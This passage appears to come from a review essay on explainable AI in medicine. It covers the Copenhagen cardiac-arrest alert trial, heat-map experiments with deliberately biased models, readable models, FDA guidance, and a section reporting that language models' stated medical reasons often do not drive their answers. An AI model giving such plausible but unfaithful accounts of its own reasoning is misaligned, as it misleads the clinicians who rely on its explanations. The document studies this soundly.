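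Error studies take a lot of work. Researchers need a registry or hospital records to establish which predictions were wrong, permission to use the recordings, and people trained to judge them. At ten minutes per call, reviewing the 170 missed arrests would take 28 hours, and reviewing the 4,900 false alarms would take about 800. With a random sample of 200 false alarms, researchers could estimate a share of 13% to within about five percentage points in 33 hours.

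The reviewers also need to be blinded to the model's result, since someone who knows that it missed an arrest will probably find a reason for the miss. In *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English call handlers, reviewers listened to every recording in full without knowing how the researchers had classified the call. They grouped phrases such as "taking the odd breath" and "she's breathing on and off" under the heading "ineffective breathing". This would also be a good way to form the word groups for a deletion test.

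Reading a call does not show why the model misclassified it. If the caller spoke broken Danish, the recogniser may have mistranscribed the words, or the classifier may have given correctly transcribed words too little weight. A developer could correct the transcript by hand and rerun the classifier. If the logit rises above the threshold, transcription errors caused the mistake. If it doesn't, attributions for the corrected transcript may show which words the classifier weighted too low.

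Reading a model's errors can also miss a shortcut that gives the right answer. The COVID-19 models made few mistakes on new images from their own sources, so a reviewer would have had few errors to read. They made many more on images from other hospitals, and a developer who has such images should review the errors on those.

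## What clinicians do when they see an explanation

During an emergency call, a call-taker who sees an alert, perhaps with a few words of explanation, has to decide whether to act on it. She can't run a deletion test or review the model's past errors first. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model shows an alert without an explanation, and a randomised trial has measured how call-takers respond. Other researchers have varied the explanation itself, mostly using written cases and scans.

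### An alert without reasons

A patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so someone else has to make the call. Once the call-taker recognises the arrest, she can tell the caller how to give chest compressions. Every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), which assessed the Copenhagen system.

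Corti's software transcribes the call as it happens. Every second, it recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far, and it shows an alert on the call-taker's main screen when the probability passes a threshold. An earlier version also used background sounds, because a patient whose heart has stopped may still gasp. Passing buses and chairs dragged across a floor sounded similar and caused many false alarms, so the developers restricted the model to words. In an example the Copenhagen researchers gave Zicari and colleagues, the probability rises when the caller says the patient is unconscious, then rises enough to set off the alert when the caller mentions blue lips.

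Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, tested the model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, including 918 cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests, while the call-takers recognised 72.4%. It was also faster, with a median recognition time of 44 seconds against 54. But only 20.9% of its flags were correct, compared with 33.0% of the call-takers' suspicions.

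As in the stroke test, part of the model's lead may have come from the call-takers' own words, because it classified each recording only at the end, after any instructions for chest compressions. It flagged 98% of the arrests that call-takers had recognised (655 of 665) but only 46% of those they had missed (117 of 253). This difference could also arise because some calls are clearer than others to both people and software. Alerts could have revealed only the 117 missed arrests that the model flagged.

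### The trial of 5,242 calls

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial in which the model ran on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. When the model flagged a possible arrest, a random number determined whether the call-taker saw the alert. The software recorded the time of the alert in both cases. All call-takers took part, so the same person would see some alerts and not others. Before the trial, they could attend one-hour introductions at staff meetings, and every alert was visible for a month.

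The main analysis covered only 654 of the 5,242 randomised calls. The researchers excluded 4,283 false alarms and another 305 calls, for example because someone had started resuscitation before phoning.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time from start of call to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
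| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Call-taker began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The differences in recognition (P = 0.15), time to recognition and instructions were not statistically significant, even though the model was more sensitive than the call-takers over all the calls it processed (85.0% compared with 77.5%). The researchers concluded that call-takers had not complied with the alerts. They thought that they should have trained the call-takers more and that the model needed to raise fewer false alarms.

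The recognition rates are weaker evidence of non-compliance than they may seem. The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, the model's approximate lead in the 2014 recordings. But call-takers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so even perfect recognition would have improved the rate by only 9.5 points. This rate was high because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which are often the clearer ones. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have had no effect or may have prevented most of the misses.

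The timing is better evidence that the alerts changed little. Call-takers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after a hidden alert and 20 seconds after a visible one. They may have ignored the visible alerts or spent those 20 seconds checking them. Zicari and colleagues report that call-takers had instructions to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which could easily take 20 seconds with a panicking caller.

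### Rival reasons for the small effect

About 30 experts in medicine, law, ethics and computer science took part in the assessment by Zicari and colleagues. It was only partly independent, because two of the trial's researchers were co-authors. The group left out Corti to avoid a conflict of interest and had no access to the details of its proprietary model. They found it unclear what in a transcript triggers an alert, and suggested that this lack of transparency, along with limited training, may have contributed to call-takers' distrust. They offered several other hypotheses that still needed testing.

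| Possible reason | Evidence for it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Call-takers did not know what had triggered the alert | The alert gave no reasons | Show the triggering words with a random half of the alerts |
| False alarms had taught them to disregard alerts | More than four in five alerts were false | Check whether each call-taker responded less after more false alarms |
| The alert was easy to overlook | It appeared on the screen and apparently made no sound | Add a sound to a random half of the alerts |
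| The system seemed designed to expose their mistakes | None beyond the general lack of response | Present it to some new staff as a learning aid and compare |

Zicari and colleagues also wonder whether call-takers had helped to design an alert that put too little pressure on them. They describe several workshops at which call-takers gave advice on the alert, but elsewhere they say that call-takers were not involved in the system's design. The second statement may refer only to the model.

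The trial's figures fit the false-alarm hypothesis well. The service had about 65 call-takers, so over 16 months each would have seen about 40 alerts, 33 of them false. Call-takers who saw no alert missed 9.5% of the arrests. At that rate, about 30 of the visible alerts, or roughly one in 85, flagged an arrest that a call-taker would otherwise have missed. Fewer than half of the call-takers would have seen even one such alert. A call-taker who concluded from experience that the alerts rarely added new information would have been right, whatever she thought of the model's transparency.

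The Copenhagen trial can't show whether explanations would have helped, because no call-taker saw an alert with one. A trial that tested this would be hard to run in one city. If explanations raised recognition of cardiac arrest from 93.1% to 95%, detecting the improvement reliably would take about 2,400 arrests in each group, or almost ten years at the Copenhagen trial's pace.

### Trust, acceptance and two kinds of accuracy

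Experiments with written cases are much faster, but they measure different outcomes, and a good result on one may say little about the others:

- Trust is how much confidence clinicians say they have in a model or its explanation.
- Acceptance is how often they follow the model's advice, or how far they move towards it.
- Accuracy when the model is right shows whether clinicians benefit from good advice.
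- Accuracy when the model is wrong shows whether they can resist bad advice.

Most of the support for SHAP plots concerns trust. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians liked the coloured bars because they could read them quickly, and many said the plots fitted their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Clinicians can apparently approve of a plot because it agrees with them, so their approval measures how plausible they find it.

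Most participants found the plots intuitive once someone had explained the axes, and some wanted the plots to include normal ranges. A sentence of clinical explanation under each plot might meet both needs, but it would also make the plot more persuasive, even when the prediction is wrong. An experiment comparing a result alone, a result with a SHAP plot, and a result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation would therefore need to include wrong predictions. Otherwise, higher acceptance in the group given the explanation could mean either that clinicians understood the model better or that the added sentence had persuaded them.

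Five clinicians at one institution rated the SHAP plots in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) as understandable and potentially helpful for planning care after weight-loss surgery. The paper cautions that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. With only five raters, they are also very weak evidence of what clinicians in general think.

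Larger studies that collect ratings of explanations also don't establish whether anyone made better decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes 97 clinicians from several specialties who reported high trust in Grad-CAM heat maps. In the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, however, Grad-CAM located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change to alter the prediction, higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

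### What heat maps add to a prediction

To measure the effect of an explanation on accuracy, researchers have to separate it from the effect of the prediction. One study in the *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* review did this with 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans in three stages:

| What the neurosurgeons had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
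| Scan and AI prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI prediction and SmoothGrad heat map | 88.5% |

Showing the prediction significantly improved the surgeons' readings, but adding the heat map did not significantly improve them further. The 0.8-point gain at that last stage corresponds to about seven of the 875 readings. The surgeons also went through the stages in a fixed order, so some may have changed an answer simply because they had another chance to think about it. Comparing only the first and last rows would make the "explainable AI" appear responsible for a six-point improvement, although nearly all of it came from the prediction.

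Digital Health Insights reports on an experiment in which physicians received an AI prediction along with explanations written by a large language model. The explanations did not significantly raise accuracy beyond the prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were correct. That could matter if a doctor who is rightly unsure orders another test. These explanations were prose rather than attributions, so the result may not apply to a list of words or a SHAP plot.

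Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations. They describe the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as "poorly understood". Much of the uncertainty is about cases where the model is wrong.

### Models with a deliberate bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

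Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, then six with a model's rating for each diagnosis. Three of the six cases used standard models, which were reasonably accurate, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps for these patients highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and has no bearing on pneumonia.

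The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the changes from that baseline:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with heat map | A serious decline remained |

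Clinicians using the standard models were 1.5 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heat maps. With about 2,000 judgements in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The heat maps did not help clinicians regain the accuracy they lost when using the biased models.

The harm from a biased model (11.3 points) was also much larger than the benefit from a standard one (2.9 points). Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the standard models for four patients in five and like the biased ones for the fifth. The average gain (0.8 × 2.9) and the average loss (0.2 × 11.3) would both be about 2.3 points, so the hospital would be no better off than without the model.

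The heat maps did highlight the irrelevant features, so unfaithful maps don't explain this result. To benefit from the maps, the clinicians had to know that the colours show what drove the rating, notice that the coloured areas were bones, connect low bone density with age, and conclude that the model had diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's age. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

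Experience with other heat maps may make the last step harder. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps highlighted a hospital tag almost as clearly for a sound model as for a faulty one. A clinician who has often seen heat maps highlight irrelevant areas for correct predictions has good reason to ignore another odd highlight, so unfaithful maps may make faithful ones less useful as warnings.

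The participants were not treating real patients, and they might have looked more carefully if they had been. The viewing device can also affect accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of radiographers and students, found lower accuracy than expected and noted that participants had viewed the X-rays on their own devices. The exact percentages in such experiments are therefore less reliable than the comparison between randomised groups, who worked under the same conditions.

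### How a sensible list can raise acceptance alone

Suppose the developers add a list of words to the cardiac arrest alert. A caller says that her father has collapsed and is unconscious, and an alert appears with the words "unconscious" and "collapsed". The call-taker has already taken both words into account. Seeing them on the screen may feel like getting a second opinion, although the model has no information beyond the call itself.

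The list may also be unfaithful. The model may have responded to the call-taker's own words, as with "ambulance" in the stroke calls. Zicari and colleagues also raise this possibility. If the list shows "unconscious" instead of those words, the call-taker has no reason to suspect that the alert is partly based on her own suspicion.

Even a faithful list may not help her judge the alert. In the error study of the same model, the caller had reported an unconscious patient in 28% of the false alarms, so "unconscious" could top the list whether the patient has fainted or their heart has stopped. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) notes that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, and recommends comparing them.

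An example with 100 alerts shows what such an overlap would mean. As in the trial, 18 of the alerts are for real arrests, but the call-taker's responses are hypothetical.

| Alert | Real arrests she acts on | False alarms she acts on | Share of her responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation; she acts on half of the alerts | 9 of 18 | 41 of 82 | 18% |
| Every list looks sensible; she acts on two thirds | 12 of 18 | 55 of 82 | 18% |
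| Lists usually look odd for false alarms; she responds selectively | 15 of 18 | 20 of 82 | 43% |

In the second row, the explanation leads the call-taker to act on more alerts of every kind, including more real arrests, without improving her judgement. Only the third row shows better judgement, and it requires lists that differ between correct and incorrect alerts. The Copenhagen researchers could check whether the lists differ by using the recorded alerts, without involving call-takers.

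Higher acceptance could still save lives, because an unnecessary ambulance usually does much less harm than a missed cardiac arrest. If call-takers had followed every alert in the trial, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, and the service would have dispatched 2.7% more ambulances. Zicari and colleagues ask whether call-takers should have to follow the alerts. A service that wants this can require it and monitor the effects. It doesn't need to persuade call-takers with a list that makes false alarms look as convincing as correct alerts.

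Researchers can test whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation or merely to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians chose insulin doses on their own, then with a model's suggested dose, and finally with both the suggested dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation so that contributions were assigned to the wrong features, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians accept as many doses with shuffled explanations as with correct ones, the content has little effect on their decisions.

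Shuffling the attributions tests whether clinicians notice a nonsensical explanation. A plausible but unfaithful list of attributions is harder to detect because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Researchers could study this by showing clinicians a sensible list that omits the cue the model actually used, such as a planted code word, and measuring how often the clinicians follow a wrong prediction.

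### What fits into 20 seconds

In the Copenhagen trial, visible alerts on real arrests appeared on average about 83 seconds into the call, and call-takers recognised the arrest 20 seconds later. Any explanation has to be useful within those 20 seconds, while the call-taker is listening, talking and perhaps calming the caller. She may have time to glance at two or three words, but not to work out whether they are faithful, what reference the method used or whether a second run would produce the same list.

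Computing the explanation also takes time. Kernel SHAP needed about eight seconds per patient in the hospital-record study by Fan and colleagues. Another model on other hardware might be faster or slower, but an eight-second delay would take up 40% of the time between the alert and the call-taker's own recognition. The software should therefore show the alert immediately and add any explanation afterwards.

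A simpler explanation might be the sentence that pushed the probability over the threshold. The model already recalculates the probability every second, so the software would only need to keep the latest part of the transcript. This would show the call-taker what had just changed, which intensive-care clinicians also wanted to know when Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed them. The attribution would be incomplete, since the final sentence may matter only because of what the caller said earlier. But the call-taker could still use it to spot a transcription error, such as "not breathing" when the caller had just said "now breathing".

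Suggesting a question to the call-taker might be more useful than giving a reason for the alert. Blomberg and colleagues examined the 117 arrests in the 2014 recordings that the model recognised and the call-takers missed. The call-taker had not asked about consciousness in 15 of these calls or about breathing in eight, so a reminder to ask would have addressed only a small share of them. In about a third of the calls where the researchers knew the caller's position, the caller was not beside the patient. Asking "Can you go to him and watch his chest?" might have helped in those calls. A list of words from the transcript would not have supplied that question, because the caller couldn't see the problem.

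Researchers could compare these options in simulated emergency calls. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) used a similar method for general practice. Physicians spoke with a patient played by a voice-based language model, and the researchers examined whether seeing AI suggestions made physicians more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis that matched an incorrect suggestion. For emergency calls, researchers could randomly give call-takers a bare alert, an alert with words or an alert with a question, and include many false alarms. They could then measure how quickly call-takers recognise an arrest and how often they act on a false alarm, without putting a patient at risk.

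Call-takers have time for a longer explanation after the call. According to Zicari and colleagues, call-takers had no structured way to get feedback from the ambulance crew, so one who dismissed an alert might never learn whether she was right. The next day, the service could show her the outcome, the transcript and the words with the largest attributions. She could then compare those words with what the caller said and replay the recording where they differ.

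## Whether attributions should be relied on or required

Hospitals and regulators have to decide what to ask of clinical models while there is still little evidence that explanations improve decisions. They could accept an opaque model based on its test results alone, insist on a model whose workings people can understand, ask for attributions as well as test results, or let a language model write out its own reasons. Much of the dispute is about what entitles a clinician to act on a prediction for a particular patient.

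### Relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods can describe roughly how a model works in general but can't justify an individual decision. They would prioritise thorough testing of models, inside and outside the hospital that developed them, and they caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), summarise them as also warning that an unfaithful explanation may give users and regulators false confidence. The experiment with deliberately biased models supports Ghassemi and colleagues, because heat maps did not restore the accuracy that clinicians had lost.

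Medicine already accepts some unexplained results. Doctors know which chemical reactions a laboratory test depends on, but they cannot explain the result of any individual test. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) make this comparison in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, then argue that clinical models need more than validation. Even a fully validated model makes random errors because medical data are noisy, and systematic errors for patients who differ from those in the training data. A doctor cannot tell from a model's good average performance whether its prediction for a particular patient is wrong.

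The Copenhagen cardiac arrest model, for example, had a sensitivity of 84.5% over all arrests, but a call-taker struggling to understand a caller with a strong accent would want the figure for such callers. Estimating a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points takes roughly 200 arrests. The service recorded 1,110 arrests in 16 months, so collecting 200 from a group that accounts for 5% of them would take almost five years. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the model.

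Validation can still provide more information about an individual case than a bare alert does. The cardiac arrest system shows the same alert whether the model gives a probability just above the threshold or close to 1. If tests show that about 70% of patients given a probability of 0.7 are in cardiac arrest, the software could display that number without attributing it to words. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, also suggest that the software should detect a dialect it can't process well enough, notify the call-taker and make no prediction. This matters because deep networks can give a wrong prediction a very high probability.

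The call-taker cannot learn from any of this why the model reached its answer, and some errors will have no warning sign. But a developer who argues that validation does not protect individual patients should test whether the proposed explanation would protect them.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations

The 2020 paper by Amann and colleagues is one of the more direct defences of post-hoc methods. They accept that an explanation built into a model will usually be more accurate than one computed afterwards, but think some approximate methods are probably useful anyway. They suggest that a global ranking of the inputs may be enough when the risk is low. They would accept good performance alone only where an explanation is impossible.

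Amann and colleagues' best example is a model at Mount Sinai hospital in New York that appeared to identify high-risk patients from X-rays but had learned to recognise the machine used for patients in intensive care. They argue that explanation methods let developers find such faults before paying for clinical validation. But by their own account, the model's performance collapsed outside Mount Sinai, so testing it on outside data could have exposed the fault without attributions. Experiments with planted shortcuts have also shown that heat maps are much less useful when nobody suspects the shortcut.

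This defence is partly compatible with the objection by Ghassemi and colleagues. A developer can use an unreliable list to choose the next experiment, because the experiment will test what the list suggests, but a clinician who uses the same list to justify a treatment has no such check. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that the problem may persist because developers train a model to predict well, and nothing in that training makes a later explanation a valid description of the computation. They recommend building the explanation into the model.

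### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case would be an equivalent model, so the hospital could use it instead of the original. If the explanation matches the model for only 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the clinician doesn't know which patients those are. A short list of rules or a simple score avoids this problem because the explanation is the calculation itself.

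*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates the benefit with an imaginary urgent-care clinic that uses a simple linear score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The staff can work out that a higher level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, would have changed the decision. They can also dispute the score if they think it gives troponin too much weight. They could not reliably do either with an attribution list for a deep network.

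Readable models also have limits. A linear model of the Copenhagen calls would have a weight for each word, word sequence and letter fragment. A call with 300 different words contains at least 299 different pairs of neighbouring words, so its full explanation could have about 600 terms, not counting letter fragments. An analyst would also have to decide how to divide the weight for "left arm" between "left" and "arm". Amann and colleagues (2022) note that even regressions and decision trees are readable only while they stay simple. They also cite experimental evidence that people may overlook errors more often with a transparent model, possibly because there is too much information to process.

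Using a readable model instead may also reduce accuracy. Rudin argues that readable models are often just as accurate when developers put enough work into them. The evidence from clinical text is mixed. Logistic regression on word counts came within 0.01 of a neural network's AUROC for predicting death within a year, and within 0.06 for detecting anxiety from speech. For emergency notes about children, a language model beat the best word-frequency model by 0.12, a difference large enough to matter to patients.

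The stroke study doesn't show whether an interpretable model would work as well for helpline calls. Larger architectures did not significantly improve on its simple network, which suggests that extra complexity gained little. But even the simple network is opaque, and comparing it with larger models doesn't show how well a smaller one would have done. A logistic regression trained on the same transcripts and tested on the same 344,030 calls would be a more informative baseline. If it came within one or two percentage points of the network on both sensitivity and PPV, the service would have little reason to accept an opaque model and then try to explain it.

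### Using a network to find readable rules

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a transformer on tables of patient data and extracted rules from its internal representation of the patients. These rules predict well in some cases, but they refer to unnamed numbers inside the network. The researchers therefore used gradients and attention to find the measurements that most influenced those numbers, then trained a small decision tree on those measurements.

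The table shows the average results for individual rules in five of the six datasets and leaves out the sixth, which predicts income. Each rule only gives a yes or no, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

| Prediction | Rule learned from the measurements alone | Rule inside the network | Readable rule found with the network's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Pima women | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
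| Heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Severity of adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare metabolic disease | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Diabetes, telephone survey | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

For heart disease, making the rule readable lowered AUROC by 0.27, which removed nearly all of the network's advantage. The exact loss is uncertain because the dataset had 303 patients and the test set only about 60. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of compressing a complex rule into two conditions on measurements such as those in a patient's chart.

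In the three diabetes datasets, the readable rule did much better than the internal rule it was supposed to translate. A faithful translation would have done equally well, because it would give the same answers. The researchers acknowledge that their readable rules are independently trained trees, and that the network only helped choose the measurements. A hospital could use such a rule alone and know exactly why it applied, but it shouldn't present the rule as an explanation of the network. The figures compare individual rules with one another, so they don't measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by replacing a complete network.

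Guide Labs built a language model that passes much of its information through a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, before producing its output. The model's logit is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that has no human-readable names. In a clinical version, a stroke score of 2.9 might consist of 1.5 for weakness on one side, 1.0 for sudden onset and 0.4 for everything the concepts don't cover.

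This account is exact only for the last step. A deep network still determines whether "weakness on one side" applies to the call, and it could do so based on the call-taker's question about the left arm. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters of their eight-billion-parameter model and that the resulting loss in performance does not grow with model size. These are the developer's own measurements on general text. They suggest that readable components are more practical than they seemed in 2019, but a hospital would still need to test one on clinical decisions.

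### Whether the need depends on the use

In 2022, Amann and colleagues used the Copenhagen cardiac arrest system to examine whether clinical models need explanations at all. Two of the people who started the project were among the co-authors. The group compared the existing system with an imagined version that explains its alerts, and concluded that the answer depends on several things:

- whether sound explanations are technically feasible for the model;
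- how well the developers have validated them;
- the context, including how quickly someone must decide;
- the role the system is supposed to play in the decision; and
- who uses it.

Amann and colleagues' most original argument is that an explanation determines whether the software supports the call-taker's decision or largely makes it for her. She remains responsible for the decision, but a bare alert gives her nothing to reason with, so she can only follow it or ignore it. They call this an algorithm-driven decision because the software leaves very little room for human judgment. With a validated explanation, she could see which words led to the alert and quickly judge how reliable it is.

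The argument probably overstates how helpless the call-taker is. When she follows the protocol and asks again about consciousness and breathing, she can base her decision on the caller's answers, which are new evidence about the patient. She could do the same if a colleague alerted her without giving reasons. Showing her the words that triggered the alert would also help less than Amann and colleagues expect if the same words, such as "unconscious", trigger both correct and false alarms.

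They also argue that nobody would have a good reason to leave out explanations that were well validated, sound and easy to understand. Few critics would disagree, because their objection is that such explanations don't yet exist for most deep networks. The paper's useful point is that systems should be examined one at a time. A doctor planning a discharge can take ten minutes to check whether the laboratory value at the top of a list is correct, while a call-taker has about 20 seconds.

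Amann and colleagues warn against laws that would require explainability in general or ban certain types of algorithm. Their position is more cautious than that of the 2020 paper with the same first author, which concluded that omitting explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine. The later paper still says explanations could build trust, but adds that they do not excuse omitting clinical validation.

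### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain an answer in fluent sentences that are much easier to read than a SHAP plot. A model might write that it suspects a stroke because the patient's arm suddenly went numb. But it produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the numb arm influenced the answer. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* describes an imaginary clinic where a nurse changes a patient's troponin result from "pending" to "elevated". The chatbot then gives different reasons, but they don't reliably show how the new result affected the decision.

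Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the reasons language models give for their answers affect those answers. Six models answered 150 multiple-choice questions from an American medical examination and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, so most of the stated reasons failed the test.

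In one example, a newborn had a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not, although the model had cited both. The model had also cited DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. These were its own conclusions rather than findings in the paper's summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed to test them.

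Language models can give different answers to an identical question, so the results need to be compared with those from asking the same question again. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and reported how consistent the answers were. The last column below is 100% minus that consistency.

| Model | Correct answers | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer differed when nothing was removed |
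|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 82% | 33% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 27% |

If the researchers used the same settings for both tests, removing a concept from OpenBioLLM's questions had almost no effect beyond the model's usual inconsistency. For MedGemma, the difference of 19 percentage points is better evidence that some of the cited concepts mattered. (The six figures for removed concepts average 25%, slightly above the 23.3% that the paper reports overall.)

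Interchangeable clues can distort the test in the other direction by hiding a real influence, as with "slurred" and "incoherent". The 23.3% therefore does not directly measure how many stated reasons were true.

Both problems also affect the paper's most surprising result, that removing a concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and generate a medical rationale afterward. But models' answers also vary more on hard questions, where models make more mistakes and almost any change could change the answer. This simpler explanation fits the researchers' finding that less consistent answers changed more often after a removal.

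Asking a second model for confirmation has similar limits. Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Much of the mismatch between lists may come from wording or chance, since a single model's lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14% when it answered the same question again. A clinician still can't treat two matching answers as two independent arguments for a diagnosis.

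Most of the models in this study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may give more accurate reasons. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) runs a broader set of tests on three leading closed models. As well as removing parts of the stated reasoning, it changes the order of the answer options and checks whether the explanations acknowledge such influences. It also compares how medical experts and laypeople judge the answers, because an explanation can sound trustworthy to a patient but worry a doctor.

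*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that experts cannot establish faithfulness by grading the text of an explanation. A model can give a complete and medically correct argument that had no part in producing its answer, so researchers have to test faithfulness by changing something and observing the result. The review found such a test for medical multiple-choice questions, but none that covers free text, follows a patient over time and forms part of a wider assessment of clinical reasoning. Emergency calls are free text, so the existing results give little evidence of how faithful a language model's reasons would be for them.

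For now, a model's written reason is weaker evidence about the model than a careful deletion test, which measures how the output changes when words are removed. The test may miss a word that matters if another word in the text can take its place. A written reason can suggest which words to delete, and a developer can then check whether the model's answer depends on them.

### What US law asks

In 2016, the US Congress removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional with recommendations. Under Criterion 4, it must also enable her to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations,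 so that she doesn't primarily rely on them. This criterion is a condition for the exemption, although it can look like a general requirement for explanations.

Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, which the FDA can regulate in the usual way. Having a basis that is hard to review does not make the software illegal. The guidance, which the agency reissued on 29 January 2026, is not binding, and developers can propose other ways to meet the criteria.

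An emergency alert cannot qualify for the exemption by adding a list of words. The FDA (2026) considers that software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also notes that people rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. Its examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm. The Copenhagen systems closely resemble this software.

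In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that time pressure used to count under the criterion on recommendations as well as Criterion 4, but now counts only under Criterion 4. Their example is software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a version that predicts future risk in general, but a version that predicts an event within 24 hours fails Criterion 4 and remains under the agency's oversight.

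Explanations also make no difference to whether many other clinical models count as devices. A network that analyses X-rays is a device with or without a heat map, because X-rays are medical images. The FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as analysing a signal, which also makes it a device. Wenstrup has suggested that a future stroke model could detect slurred speech, and such a model would probably be a device for the same reason.

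Criterion 4 matters most for software that a clinician uses without time pressure. FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data and methods behind the algorithm, and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant information about the patient, such as missing or unexpected values. Developers can provide most of this through ordinary documentation, without looking inside the model.

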